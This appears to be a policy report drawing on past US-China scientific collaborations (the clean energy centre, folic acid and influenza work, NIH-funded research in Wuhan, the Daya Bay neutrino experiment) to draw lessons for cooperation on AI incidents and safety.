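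Auditors asked 12 participating American organisations about intellectual property, and eight called the Technology Management Plan helpful. The others said it had made no difference or they had not had occasion to test it. One American participant wanted to license its technology to several Chinese companies, but its Chinese partner wanted an exclusive licence. The American participant said the plan helped it get the arrangement it wanted without a quarrel. None of the organisations reported a significant problem with how the department was handling the risks.

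But American participants had shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only 3 of more than 80 projects. The seven companies that discussed this with GAO all had their own strategies for protecting their property. Several were reluctant to share with any potential competitor, wherever it was based, and three had additional worries about China, such as whether its courts would protect them. The two vehicle companies among them said they would not share intellectual property in any joint research of this kind.

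The plan therefore made companies comfortable about joining but did little to change what they would share. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, had already found that many participants felt reassured by the plan but few had tested whether they could enforce it. Caution about sharing was sensible, because a contract offers some compensation after a partner misuses a secret but cannot undo the disclosure.

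Department officials accepted that companies should hold back their most valuable property if the risk was too great, and said that researchers could still do worthwhile work without it. The vehicles consortium provides some of the best evidence for this. To find out how long a battery lasts, engineers must run it down repeatedly under different conditions, which can take months or years. Several American and Chinese organisations agreed to exchange their test data, and the consortium's representatives told GAO that this had saved them months of testing.

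Two power companies in the coal consortium went further and gave researchers their operating and cost data. Huaneng had installed equipment to capture carbon dioxide at its Shidongkou power station near Shanghai, and reported a cost of nearly $30 a tonne, excluding compression and transport. Duke Energy was considering similar equipment for its Gibson plant in Indiana. A team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used the data to model Huaneng's system at the Gibson plant and estimated a cost of $60 to $68 a tonne. The team attributed most of the difference to the cost of capital. GAO describes the estimate as significantly lower than earlier ones for an American plant.

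Duke did not get Huaneng's designs, but it learned something it could not easily have found out alone. Shared measurements can be valuable even when partners keep the underlying technology to themselves. An AI company would probably treat a model's parameters and training methods as background property, and the Center's record gives little reason to expect that a contract would persuade the company to share them with a Chinese rival. Test results would be easier to share, although a model's ability to find security flaws is much more sensitive information than a battery's lifetime.

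### What five years of research produced

By the end of 2015 the Center had reported 44 significant research results, 13 invention disclosures, 26 patent applications and 15 products on the market. An invention disclosure is a confidential description that starts the process of seeking a patent. The Department of Energy had committed $47.5 million to the Center, including some money for its second five years, and American partners had contributed a similar amount.

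These figures can't be used to judge whether the Center did well. Officials tracked 19 key measures but set no target for any of them, so GAO had nothing to compare the results with. The officials said that the Center was a new kind of programme and that nobody can predict what research will find. Both points are fair, but the officials could have set rough targets after the first year or two. The only target they set was for a lesser measure, that 100 per cent of projects be joint.

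The counts are also shaky. The annual report lists 33 disclosures of intellectual property from the vehicles consortium alone in its first four years, 21 in the United States and 12 in China, far more than the 13 invention disclosures GAO listed for the whole Center. The two documents presumably count different things, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either total.

How much the Americans and Chinese invented together is more important. By mid-2013 all three consortia had reported new intellectual property, but Lewis found that very little of it came from work involving participants from both countries. Her finding deserves weight because she was broadly sympathetic to the Center and had worked at the laboratory that managed its buildings research. But it covers only the first two or three years, and joint inventions may take longer.

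The Center's best-known products fit her description. Dow Chemical and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee developed a liquid sealant that workers spray around windows to stop air leaks. Dow patented it, and it won an innovation award in 2016. Another American company, ClimateMaster, worked with Oak Ridge on an efficient heat pump. Chinese institutions contributed to the wider research and provided places to demonstrate the technology, including a building in Beijing where Dow could show its sealant to potential customers. But in each case an American company and an American government laboratory produced the central invention, and they could have worked together without a programme in China.

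The vehicle researchers also divided up some of their work. In one project on the parts that deliver power to a car's wheels, the Chinese team concentrated on purely electric vehicles and the American team on hybrids. This may have been efficient, and the teams could still compare methods, but it was closer to coordination than to the collaboration the founders wanted.

According to Lewis, one reason for the shortage of joint inventions was that scientists without legal training tended to avoid negotiating over intellectual property unless they knew their institution would support them, even when this meant giving up a promising collaboration. The Center tried to help with workshops, a guide and a panel of volunteer lawyers. About 1,200 people attended its workshops and training sessions on intellectual property, more than the number of researchers it supported.

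The World Resources Institute's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*, which surveyed leaders and researchers in the coal consortium, concluded that administrative, organisational and technical differences between the countries also made effective cooperation difficult. It recommended putting more resources into joint research, involving companies at every stage, and improving communication at all levels. It expressed hope for "more solid achievements" in the next five years, which implies that there had not been enough in the first five.

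Companies had reasons to take part that had little to do with invention. Almost all the American firms that Lewis asked said a major advantage was that government backing made it easier to get approval for demonstration projects in China. Many spent far more of their own money than they received in public support. Industry paid for all five demonstration buildings in China, and American suppliers hoped to influence Chinese building standards and then sell products that met them. The buildings consortium reported that it had helped bring about 13 new codes and standards by 2014.

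China gained more efficient buildings and a close look at American products, in return for giving American companies access to an enormous construction market. This was a reasonable exchange, and it explains why firms that would not share their technology still wanted to take part. American AI companies would have less incentive to join safety work with China if they could not sell their models there.

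### The 2014 climate announcement

Officials claimed another benefit, which they could not quantify. Energy Department officials told GAO that trust built through the Center had helped to make possible Obama and Xi Jinping's joint announcement of new climate commitments in November 2014. The United States set a target for cutting its emissions, and China said it intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. State Department officials said their own programme, the Climate Change Working Group, had helped in the same way. Both groups of officials thought the announcement had helped to bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. If the Energy Department officials were right about the Center, this contribution mattered more than all its patents.

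The claim has some support. The World Resources Institute also credits the Center with helping to build mutual trust on climate change, and the Center brought senior officials together regularly. The new energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, met China's science minister at the Center's steering committee in Beijing in July 2014, four months before the announcement. Such contacts may well have made the later talks easier. However, the officials who made the claim to GAO had helped to run the programmes they were praising, and they gave GAO no way to test what they said.

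The claim that the Working Group created trust is doubtful if it refers to the group's technical work. The governments launched the group in 2013, but its clean energy projects began only in fiscal year 2014 or 2015, and fiscal year 2015 started just a month before the November 2014 announcement. By September 2015 the projects had trained only 48 people. If the group created trust before the announcement, it must have done so mostly through meetings between officials.

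Lewis gives a different explanation in the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *What Comes Next for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* (2024), crediting John Kerry, who as secretary of state introduced a high-level dialogue on climate change and worked closely with his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua. She had told Congress's commission in 2014 that China wanted the United States to treat it as an equal in direct talks, whereas in United Nations negotiations it spoke for developing countries. That gave Beijing a motive for a joint announcement whether or not the two countries' engineers worked well together.

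Diplomacy also influenced the Center to some extent. As part of the 2014 announcement, the presidents extended the Center for another five years and added research on energy and water, according to Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *China-US Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*. Leaders who have decided to cooperate need something practical to announce, and they can easily extend a programme that already works.

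Donald Trump's first term is probably the best test of the Center's political influence. The Center kept working through most of that term, but his administration still scaled back climate engagement with China and took the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Whatever trust the researchers had built did not prevent that. The Center may have helped diplomats who already wanted an agreement, but there is little sign that it could create the political will for one.

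### How the Center ended

The second phase started well. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Agreement on The Technology Management Plan* for the new water and energy consortium records that the consortium's leaders signed a five-year research plan on 1 July 2016. The vehicles consortium signed its own plan the same day. Breaking Energy's *Department of Energy Selects UC Berkeley to Lead Consortium* (2015) reported that the two countries intended to spend $50 million on water and energy over the five years, each paying half.

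The Center also lasted longer than some related programmes. The US Trade and Development Agency, which had helped American clean energy companies export to China, decided to stop operating there from fiscal year 2019. The Center was still running in February 2020, more than halfway through its second phase, when the Department of Energy finally told GAO that it had created performance targets.

The buildings consortium was still active the following year. CERC-BEE (2021), its summary brochure from that July, describes a "ten-year initiative" with more than 230 researchers from 75 organisations. It lists 26 products, 22 pieces of copyrighted software and 82 peer-reviewed papers since the start. The brochure was written for supporters and is not impartial, but the number of products alone makes it unlikely that the research stopped because it was no longer producing results.

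The research plans ran out around 2021, and no third phase followed. In June 2022 Lewis said in *The State of U.S.-China Climate Cooperation*, an episode of the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast, that nothing like the Center was happening under President Joe Biden "because the politics just don't allow it". The pandemic had made matters worse by stopping nearly all travel between the countries. Biden's government was still talking to China about climate change, including how to measure and reduce methane emissions, but joint work on science and technology had become unacceptable.

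The legal framework seems to have outlasted the research. The Protocol had an initial term of ten years, then renewed automatically every five years as long as the 1979 science agreement remained in force. Either government could withdraw with 90 days' notice. The Center was still operating in 2020, so the Protocol had probably renewed in November 2019 and would have been due for renewal again in November 2024. The science agreement lapsed in August 2024, according to the U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *A Victim of Geopolitical Tensions*. The U.S. Department of Energy now lists the Protocol as expired, without an end date or a reason, but still lists the coal consortium's Technology Management Plan as "Active".

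Politics is therefore the most likely reason the Center was allowed to expire. It needed new money and new research plans every five years, so a government could end it by doing nothing. There is no sign of a spying scandal like the one that stopped the nuclear exchanges, and the companies that GAO interviewed had reported no serious problems with their intellectual property. General suspicion of China may still have contributed, since it was a large part of why joint technology research was so hard to defend in Washington by 2021. Five years earlier, one participant had warned GAO that belonging to a programme run by two governments could become a risk if relations between them worsened.

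## Joint disease research and surveillance

American and Chinese doctors and public health officials have worked together since the early 1980s. Their best-known study showed that a cheap vitamin pill could prevent a serious birth defect. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, they helped build a Chinese network that detects new strains of influenza. As with an AI accident, the country where a disease outbreak starts has the first information about it and may have reasons to withhold it.

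### The folic acid study

In 1983 Yan Renying, a professor of obstetrics at Beijing Medical University, feared that too many babies were dying in Shunyi, a county on the edge of Beijing. She asked the World Health Organization (WHO) for help, and it sent Brian McCarthy, an epidemiologist on loan from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Neural tube defects turned out to cause a third of the deaths. These conditions, which include spina bifida, occur when a baby's brain or spine fails to form properly in the first month of pregnancy. Shunyi had 7.3 cases per 1,000 births, and one of its townships had nearly 17.

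Kowal (2007), in *Peking University and the Centers for Disease Control*, explains why the research needed both countries. American scientists suspected that a lack of vitamins caused the defects, but the United States had so few cases that a study there would have taken a decade or longer. Women in the comparison group might also have heard about the study in the news and bought vitamins themselves. China had about a quarter of the world's cases, and research cost much less there. But the country was just emerging from the Cultural Revolution, when the authorities had sent many health professionals to the countryside. Few people in China knew how to run a rigorous study, and the Americans could train more.

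It took eight years to persuade superiors, find money and calm political suspicions. The project nearly ended after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, but the two institutions signed an agreement in 1991. Robert Berry, the American director, moved to Beijing that year and stayed until 1996.

*Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (Berry, Li and colleagues, 1999) reports on a public health campaign that ran between 1993 and 1995 in a northern region, where the defects were common, and a southern region, where they were rarer. The campaign asked women to take 400 micrograms of folic acid a day from their premarital medical examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. The researchers found 102 affected fetuses or infants among the 130,142 women who took the pills at some point, and 173 among the 117,689 who took none.

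The effect was much larger in the north. Northern women who registered before becoming pregnant and took no pills had 4.8 cases per 1,000 pregnancies, compared with 1.0 among women who took them around the time of conception. Those who took more than 80 per cent of their pills had an 85 per cent lower risk. In the south the rate fell from 1.0 to 0.6, a reduction of 41 per cent, though the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 64 per cent. Northern diets probably contained less folate, the natural form of the vitamin, according to *Folic acid supplements and perinatal mortality in China*, a later study using the same women's records.

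Berry and his Chinese colleagues began planning a randomised trial in 1988, according to CDC, but in the study they eventually ran, women chose whether to take the pills. Those who did may already have been healthier or better fed, which could account for some of the modest difference in the south but is unlikely to explain the nearly fivefold difference in the north.

Both countries used the results. The rate in southern China was similar to the American one, so the study suggested that American women could benefit too, and CDC's *Folic acid use in China reduces neural tube birth defects* (1999) linked the findings to an education campaign already under way in the United States. *Socioeconomic inequality in periconceptional folic acid supplementation in China* recounts that China's health ministry and disabled people's federation released a plan to increase folic acid use in 2001, but the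 government did not include supplements for rural women in a package of public health services until 2009, a decade after the results. Li Zhu, the Chinese director, helped the ministry turn the findings into policy, according to his biography in CDC's *We Were There* (2023).

Kowal's account is admiring and relies heavily on the two directors, who credit their success to patience and friendship, but some of its practical details are more informative. More than 16,000 health workers collected the data, and the team sent reports back to the counties so that local officials could see and correct their mistakes. The team lost track of only 5 per cent of the women. Ethics boards in both countries approved the project, and in 2024 researchers were still publishing work based on its records.

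This is the clearest success among the cases so far, because it produced a result that saves lives and that neither country could easily have obtained alone. The knowledge also had no military use and little commercial value. A joint AI project would seldom be so clearly needed, since both countries have advanced models and people who can test them.

### SARS and the influenza network

Influenza cooperation is almost as old. Under an agreement signed in 1989, the CDC helped a Chinese institute collect samples from patients, and China sent hundreds a year to the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta. Scientists use such samples to choose the strains for each year's vaccine.

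Investigating an outbreak proved harder than collecting routine samples. In 1997 H5N1 bird flu killed a third of the people it infected in Hong Kong, and scientists suspected that it came from southern China. The following year the Chinese government let a WHO team that included CDC staff visit the area. But officials had closed the live bird markets, refused to show the visitors an ordinary poultry farm and played them a video of a high-tech one instead. Someone familiar with the visit called it a "complete whitewash", according to Seligsohn's *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*.

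SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in Guangdong province in late 2002. Local officials hid it from the national government. The WHO learned of it from an unofficial source in February 2003 and asked Beijing for information. Beijing replied that the outbreak was under control. In late March a second WHO team, half of it from the CDC, arrived in Beijing and waited eleven days for permission to visit Guangdong. Permission came on 3 April, the day after the WHO issued its toughest travel warning yet. By then a separate outbreak was spreading in Beijing, which the public learned about from Jiang Yanyong, a retired military doctor.

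On 20 April the government admitted the scale of the Beijing outbreak, removed the health minister and the city's mayor, and began to welcome foreign help. About 40 CDC staff joined the WHO's Beijing office, entering China on United Nations papers instead of American official passports. Seligsohn, a political scientist who supports cooperation through the WHO, argues convincingly that China found it easier to accept Americans when they came from an international organisation.

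The embarrassment led to much closer cooperation. The CDC and China's new disease control agency, China CDC, signed an influenza agreement in 2004. The US health department (HHS) and China's health ministry signed a broader one in 2005, which set up a joint programme office inside China CDC and a committee of 11 senior officials and experts to oversee the work (HHS, 2005). They renewed it in 2010, and the National Health Commission's *China and US cooperate in new emerging and re-emerging contagious diseases* (2014) reported plans to renew it again.

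China's influenza network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals before 2005 to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals by 2014. The Chinese government provided most of the funding, including the equivalent of $46 million in 2009, according to *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019). The Americans mainly provided training, quality checks and new testing methods. Fifteen Chinese scientists trained in Atlanta, some for as long as 18 months, and returned to teach others. In 2010 the WHO made the Chinese centre one of its six main influenza laboratories. Chinese scientists had been able to cite this status as a goal when arguing for more support at home.

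Information also flowed from the United States to China. When a new strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, the CDC gave the Chinese centre the virus's genetic sequence, which allowed China to develop test kits quickly and distribute them across the country.

Shu and colleagues, who worked for the two agencies, naturally describe a success, but they acknowledge weak coordination with China's animal health authorities. Seligsohn reports the same problem. China CDC promptly reported human cases of H5N1, while the agricultural authorities kept missing outbreaks among birds, even though thousands of birds would fall ill at once. China CDC could share only what it had, and much of the useful information about bird flu belonged to another ministry.

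### H7N9

The network faced its biggest test in 2013, when another bird flu, H7N9, began to infect people. The first known patients, a father and son in Shanghai, fell ill on 19 February. WHO (2013), a report by a joint mission of Chinese and international experts, gives the dates that followed:

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Shanghai reports three unexplained pneumonia cases to the national health authorities |
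| 24 March | Shanghai sends patients' throat swabs to China CDC |
| 29 March | China CDC finishes sequencing the virus and identifies it as new |
| 31 March | China notifies the WHO, and China CDC publishes the genetic sequences |
| 5 April | The WHO publishes China CDC's method for detecting the virus |
| 22 April | China has sent 15 shipments of the virus to 13 recipients |

China CDC told the world a week after it received the first swabs. The US CDC immediately began work on its own test, and American regulators cleared it for emergency use on 22 April, according to *Emergence of Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Causing Severe Human Illness* (2013). Two US CDC epidemiologists travelled to China to help analyse the data, and two senior Chinese scientists spent three months in Atlanta learning to sequence the virus in more detail.

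International rules governed most of this sharing. The International Health Regulations require governments to tell the WHO about outbreaks that could spread abroad. China CDC put the sequences in GISAID, a public database, and shipped the viruses under a WHO framework that also covers how countries share the benefits of research on them. The agreements with Washington mattered more in preparing for the outbreak, because they had helped train the people who identified the virus.

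The joint mission's praise for China's openness deserves some caution because Chinese officials made up nearly half of the team. But laboratories abroad could examine the published sequences and the viruses for themselves.

Four years later, China was much less open about the same disease. After a severe wave of infections, the United States asked for samples of the latest H7N9 viruses. By August 2018 it had been waiting for more than a year, Baumgaertner (2018) reported in *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus*. An American official quoted in the University of Toledo's *China has not provided samples of the dangerous virus, H7N9* (2018) said such transfers normally took several months. The delay mattered because the virus had changed, and the vaccine in the American stockpile might no longer work. H7N9 had killed 625 of the 1,567 people known to have caught it.

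The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Persistence, persuasion pays off with critical global health security story* connects the dispute with American trade policy. The delay began months before Washington proposed tariffs on Chinese medical products in April 2018, so the tariffs can at most have prolonged it. Poultry World's *China 'withholding' H7N9 virus sample* (2018) reports that Britain had also requested a sample without success, and that its sources said the stated reason was "safety considerations". The WHO framework could not make China send the viruses, whatever the real reason for the delay.

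### The Beijing office before COVID-19

Meanwhile, the American CDC cut its staff in China from 44 in March 2017 to 14 in March 2020, according to agency figures in *Biden Exaggerates CDC Cuts in China*. Most of those who lost their jobs were Chinese employees, some of whom had worked there longer than any American and knew the system well. The division responsible for stopping new epidemics shrank from 14 people to five, none of them American.

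The US National Science Foundation also closed its Beijing office in 2018, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) closed its own in 2019, according to Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*. An American official told Reuters that the White House saw the relationship as one-sided and of no benefit to the United States. China was also making research harder by requiring, from April 2018, that data from international projects pass through government centres before foreign scientists could use them.

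The most important loss was probably Linda Quick, the only CDC employee who worked inside China CDC. She trained the Chinese epidemiologists who investigate outbreaks. Quick left in July 2019, after learning that her post would end that September. A few months later, people in Wuhan began to fall ill with COVID-19. The CDC said the post ended because the Chinese programme no longer needed an adviser, which was partly true. American officials had argued for years over whether China should pay for its own training. But the CDC also lost an informal source of news, which by then was the post's main value to the United States.

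In Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*, Bao-Ping Zhu, who once held the job, says governments could have moved much faster if someone had still been there. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, doubts having someone there would have made a big difference, because the Chinese authorities were suppressing information.

The timing suggests that an adviser could have given the world days, or perhaps two or three weeks, of extra warning. Wuhan officials seem at first to have kept the outbreak from Beijing, so an adviser there might have heard nothing in early December. The WHO's Beijing office found a notice on the Wuhan government's website on 31 December, and the heads of the American and Chinese disease control agencies spoke by telephone by 3 January. But China did not acknowledge that the virus was spreading between people until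 20 January, and an American adviser who knew the investigators might have learned that sooner. On 6 January the US CDC offered to send a team, which China did not accept. Two American experts entered China in mid-February as part of a WHO mission.

Better information would have helped only if Washington had acted on it. Seligsohn finds little sign that the American government used what its experts learned on that mission, such as the value of isolating patients in separate fever hospitals.

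The two governments also argued about the data. China published the virus's genome on 11 January, and Seligsohn notes that it responded much faster than it did to SARS. But the Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before its release. In 2013, by contrast, China CDC published the H7N9 sequences two days after completing them.

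In June 2025, a WHO expert group on the origin of the virus reported that China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or the information the group wanted about animals in Wuhan's markets and work in the city's laboratories. The group considered natural spread from animals the best-supported explanation, but could not rule out a laboratory accident without that information. Seligsohn's view in 2022 that China was not hiding anything it knew about the virus's origin is now hard to maintain.

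### American money for research in Wuhan

The dispute over the laboratories was especially awkward for the US government because it had paid for some of the research. After SARS, scientists wanted to find dangerous animal viruses before they infected people. *Synergistic China–US Ecological Research is Essential for Global Emerging Infectious Disease Preparedness* describes a USAID programme that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, as well as joint research on the origins of SARS-like coronaviruses that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported.

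From 2014 the NIH funded a study of bat coronaviruses through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan institute. Researchers collected viruses from bats and, in some experiments, combined parts of different viruses to see which could infect human cells. The research might have given warning of the next epidemic, but critics feared that such experiments could cause an epidemic.

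In October 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice in one experiment had become sicker from a combined virus than from the original, and that EcoHealth had violated the terms of its grant by not reporting this promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the result. The NIH also said the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

A January 2023 audit by the US health department's inspector general found that the NIH had recognised risks in the research but had not monitored EcoHealth effectively or acted in time. EcoHealth had submitted one annual progress report nearly two years late. When the NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and electronic files, EcoHealth could not get them. The auditors also criticised the NIH for cancelling the grant improperly in April 2020. The health department later barred the Wuhan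 institute from federal funding for ten years and EcoHealth for five.

Because the notebooks are missing, the American government cannot show what happened in experiments it paid for. That is a serious failure even if the work was harmless, though the missing notebooks do not prove that anything went wrong in Wuhan.

Supporters of cooperation usually point to the vacant US posts in Beijing, while opponents point to the missing laboratory notebooks. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern different arrangements. Quick worked beside Chinese colleagues every day and could hear about problems informally. The NIH paid an intermediary and relied on written reports from a laboratory it could not enter. In 2019 the US government gave up Quick's arrangement, which was cheaper and more informative, while it was still funding the riskier one through the NIH.

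The EcoHealth case is a strong argument against paying for dangerous joint AI experiments in the other country when the partner there has only promised to supply records later. The partners could instead keep a full copy of the records in both countries from the first day, or do only work that would cause little harm if access ended, and neither precaution would have cost much in Wuhan.

### Reporting bad news

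H7N9 was relatively easy for China to report in 2013 because the country's new laboratories had identified the unknown virus within a week and officials had no misconduct to hide. SARS and COVID-19 were harder because local officials had already concealed cases, so any honest report would also reveal the cover-up. As a result, the same agency, with many of the same people and much better equipment than in 2003, reported H7N9 quickly but COVID-19 slowly.

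A hotline between capitals does little to solve this problem, because the people who know first often hide the news from their own government. In 2003, Beijing could not have shared information about SARS that Guangdong had not reported to it. An AI company whose model had caused harm might be just as reluctant to tell its regulators, and the two governments can share only what they know through the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. News of SARS reached the outside world through an unofficial tip and a retired doctor. Protecting such people, and making sure they already have foreign colleagues they trust, may do more for early warning than another official hotline.

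Outside pressure worked to some extent in 2003 because the WHO's travel warnings threatened the Chinese economy. The WHO also issued them for other countries, so Beijing could not easily claim it was being singled out. No international body has similar power over AI. Requests from a rival government are easier to refuse, especially when that government would refuse the same requests. Seligsohn thinks it very unlikely that the United States would invite foreign inspectors into one of its own research facilities, as it demanded that China do.

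Governments can make incidents easier to report by separating the technical facts from the question of blame. A genetic sequence lets other countries develop tests without revealing which official ignored the first patients. The AI equivalent would be a short description of how a model got around its controls, detailed enough for the other side to check its own systems but without saying who was at fault. Engineers would have to send it within days, by a deadline agreed in advance, because the delay in releasing the COVID-19 genome shows that officials may hold back even technical facts once an incident becomes political. Some AI failures would still be unsuitable for sharing this way, since a precise account of how a model broke into a computer network could also help someone repeat the attack.

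## The Daya Bay neutrino experiment

At Daya Bay, on the coast of southern China near Hong Kong, American and Chinese physicists measured how often neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle, change from one type into another. The experiment ran from December 2011 to December 2020. The Americans built about half of the detectors, worked on site and co-authored the results with their Chinese colleagues, whereas in Wuhan the American government could not get the records of research it had paid for. *How the Daya Bay experiment helped China build a neutrino legacy*, by Xin (2021), calls Daya Bay the largest collaboration between the two countries in basic research.

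### What the physicists measured

Neutrinos are extremely light particles that pass through almost everything. They come in three types, electron, muon and tau, and they change type as they travel. Nuclear reactors give off huge numbers of electron antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of electron neutrinos. The Daya Bay detectors could register only the electron type, so any antineutrino that changed type on the way seemed to vanish. The share that changes type over a kilometre or two depends on a quantity called theta-13.

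By the early 2000s physicists knew the approximate values of the two similar quantities that govern other changes of neutrino type, but for theta-13 they had only an upper limit, and many suspected it was zero. If it was above zero, later experiments could look for differences between neutrinos and antineutrinos, which might help explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter.

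An, Bai and colleagues (2012), in *Observation of electron-antineutrino disappearance at Daya Bay*, give a simplified formula for the share of antineutrinos that arrive unchanged:

P ≈ 1 − sin²2θ₁₃ × sin²(1.267 Δm² L / E)

L is the distance from the reactor in metres, E is the antineutrino's energy in millions of electronvolts, and Δm² is the difference between the squared masses of two kinds of neutrino, about 0.0025 electronvolts squared. The term sin²2θ₁₃ is the largest share of antineutrinos that can vanish, and the term after it rises and falls with distance. At a typical energy of 4 million electronvolts, the latter is about 0.15 at 500 metres and 0.93 at 1,650 metres. The share that vanishes is therefore small at the nearer detectors and close to its maximum at the farther ones.

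### Near and far detectors

Each detector held 20 tonnes of a liquid containing a little gadolinium. An antineutrino that struck a proton in the liquid produced a flash of light and a neutron. Gadolinium then captured the neutron, usually within 200 microseconds, and caused a second flash. This pair of flashes let the physicists distinguish antineutrinos from most other events.

The physicists could not have worked out how many antineutrinos had vanished from a single detector's count without knowing exactly how many the reactors emitted and what share the detector caught. They avoided most of this difficulty by making the detectors as nearly identical as possible and placing some near the reactors and others farther away. If every detector misses the same share of antineutrinos, the ratio between the far and near counts stays the same. For example, some neutrons drifted into the target from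 the liquid around it. The physicists could have been wrong about the size of this effect by 1.5 per cent, but it varied between detectors by only about 0.02 per cent. They also put detectors side by side in the same hall to check that their counts matched.

Comparing near and far detectors also made the result less dependent on the Chinese company that ran the power plant. The company supplied the data on each reactor's power and fuel, which the physicists used to predict how many antineutrinos each reactor would emit. *Precision measurement of reactor antineutrino oscillation at kilometer-scale baselines by Daya Bay* (An, Bai and colleagues, 2022) calculates that the comparison cancelled 95 per cent of the uncertainty specific to each reactor. An accidental or deliberate error in the company's figures would mostly have cancelled out too.

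For its first result, the collaboration used blind analysis to guard against researchers steering towards the answer they expect, since someone who dislikes a result may look for mistakes only until it improves. The analysts did not know the exact distances to the reactors, the history of the reactors' power output or the mass of liquid in each detector until they had settled on their methods, so they could not tell how a change in method would affect theta-13. A separate analysis, which measured energy and selected events differently, gave consistent results.

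### The first and final results

The collaboration announced its first result in Beijing on 8 March 2012, ahead of two competing experiments. The far detectors had recorded about 6 per cent fewer antineutrinos than the physicists expected from the near detectors' measurements. This gave a value for theta-13 that was 5.2 standard deviations from zero. If theta-13 were zero, chance would produce so large a gap less than once in a million attempts.

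| | First result (2012) | Final result (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of data | 55 | 3,158 |
| Antineutrino candidates | about 91,000 | 5.55 million |
| sin²2θ₁₃ | 0.092 ± 0.017 | 0.0851 ± 0.0024 |
| Uncertainty as a share of the value | about 18 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

The 2012 uncertainty in the table combines a statistical part of 0.016 with 0.005 for possible faults in the measurement. The final value lies well within that uncertainty. The competing experiments, RENO in South Korea and Double Chooz in France, obtained values that agree with Daya Bay's, which is better evidence than repeated checks inside one collaboration. Daya Bay clearly left behind something that people can use. Neutrino experiments in Japan and the United States use the measurement, and Berkeley Lab's *Scientists Say Farewell to Daya Bay Site, Proceed with Final Data Analysis* (2020) predicted that nobody was likely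 to improve on its precision for decades.

### Who built and paid for it

Kam-Biu Luk, a physicist from Hong Kong who worked at Berkeley, began looking for a site for the experiment in 2003. Daya Bay had powerful reactors next to mountains that would shield the detectors from cosmic rays. *Cultures Collaborate at Daya Bay* (Cofield) reports that the power plant did not answer Luk's first enquiry, and that the project began to progress only after Chinese colleagues became involved. Luk's main partner was Yifang Wang of the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing.

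China paid for the tunnels and buildings and about half of the experimental equipment. The United States paid $35 million for most of the remaining equipment. An early report in Physics World put the equipment at $68 million, and Xin writes that the US Department of Energy paid about a third of the total. These figures are consistent if the civil engineering cost China roughly another $35 million. Luk and the American project manager, Bill Edwards, told Cofield that building everything in the United States would have cost around $100 million. Wang said it would have been difficult to raise all the money in China without American participation.

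The two sides also depended on each other's equipment. The University of Wisconsin–Madison built the apparatus that filled the detectors and measured the mass of liquid in them, and it reports that its engineers and physicists were continuously on site to supervise installation. Brookhaven National Laboratory worked with the Chinese institute on the liquid. A Chinese undergraduate, Liangjian Wen, was assigned to develop reflecting panels that reduced the number of light sensors needed and saved about 20 million yuan.

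The Chinese physicists dealt with the power plant and the Chinese government. Wang said they often did not tell the Americans about problems because "even if they knew they couldn't help". The teams tried to combine American and Chinese safety rules, then disagreed over whose to apply, partly because neither knew the other's system well. They also waited a year for permission to use radioactive material to test the detectors. These difficulties were tedious but manageable, and they concerned how to do the work rather than whether either country should do it.

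The physicists published as a single collaboration, with one alphabetical list of authors from every country involved. Several groups within the collaboration checked the analysis, so no single institution could decide the result. China also gained a new field of research, as its neutrino team grew from a handful of people in the early 2000s to about 100 by 2021.

### The Beijing collider

Daya Bay benefited from three decades of earlier contact. Chinese scientists began visiting American national laboratories regularly in 1973, while designing their country's first large particle accelerator, according to The Foreign Service Journal. In 1979 the two governments signed an agreement on high-energy physics. The agreement's first major product was the Beijing Electron-Positron Collider, which smashes electrons into their antimatter counterparts, according to Symmetry's *30 years of US-China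 high energy physics cooperation* (2009).

In 1981 Wolfgang Panofsky, who later criticised the Cox Report, was director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. That year he and Tsung-Dao Lee, a Chinese American Nobel laureate, suggested the type of collider that China should build, according to *Beijing Accelerator Laboratory*. The collider's design drew heavily on Stanford's machines. The historian Zuoyue Wang writes in *Controlled Exchanges* that China made Panofsky its official adviser on the project on Lee's recommendation. Construction began in October 1984, and the collider produced its first collisions four years later.

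The Beijing institute had gained experience running a large experiment with foreigners at the collider. Yifang Wang led that collider's BESIII experiment, the largest American-Chinese collaboration in China before Daya Bay. He had also done research at MIT and Stanford and worked with Luk on a neutrino experiment in Japan. Even so, Luk said he had concerns at the start, because working with Chinese colleagues elsewhere was different from building something in China. A new AI project could draw on some personal ties, but not on a shared institution with a comparable history.

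### Why politics did not stop it

Daya Bay ended because it had met its goals. In 2012 its leaders expected to run it for another three or four years, but it ran for more than eight. Yifang Wang stopped the data-taking on 12 December 2020, while 1.7 million people watched online. The teams reused some of the electronics in China's next neutrino experiment and gave more than 80 tonnes of detector liquid to an experiment in Japan.

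The Daya Bay experiment survived a difficult decade in US-China relations. Congress banned NASA from bilateral work with China in 2011, the year the detectors began taking data, and a trade war started in 2018. The most obvious explanation for the experiment's survival is that theta-13, the quantity it measured, has no military or commercial use. The physicists also intended to publish their results, so there was little secret information to steal.

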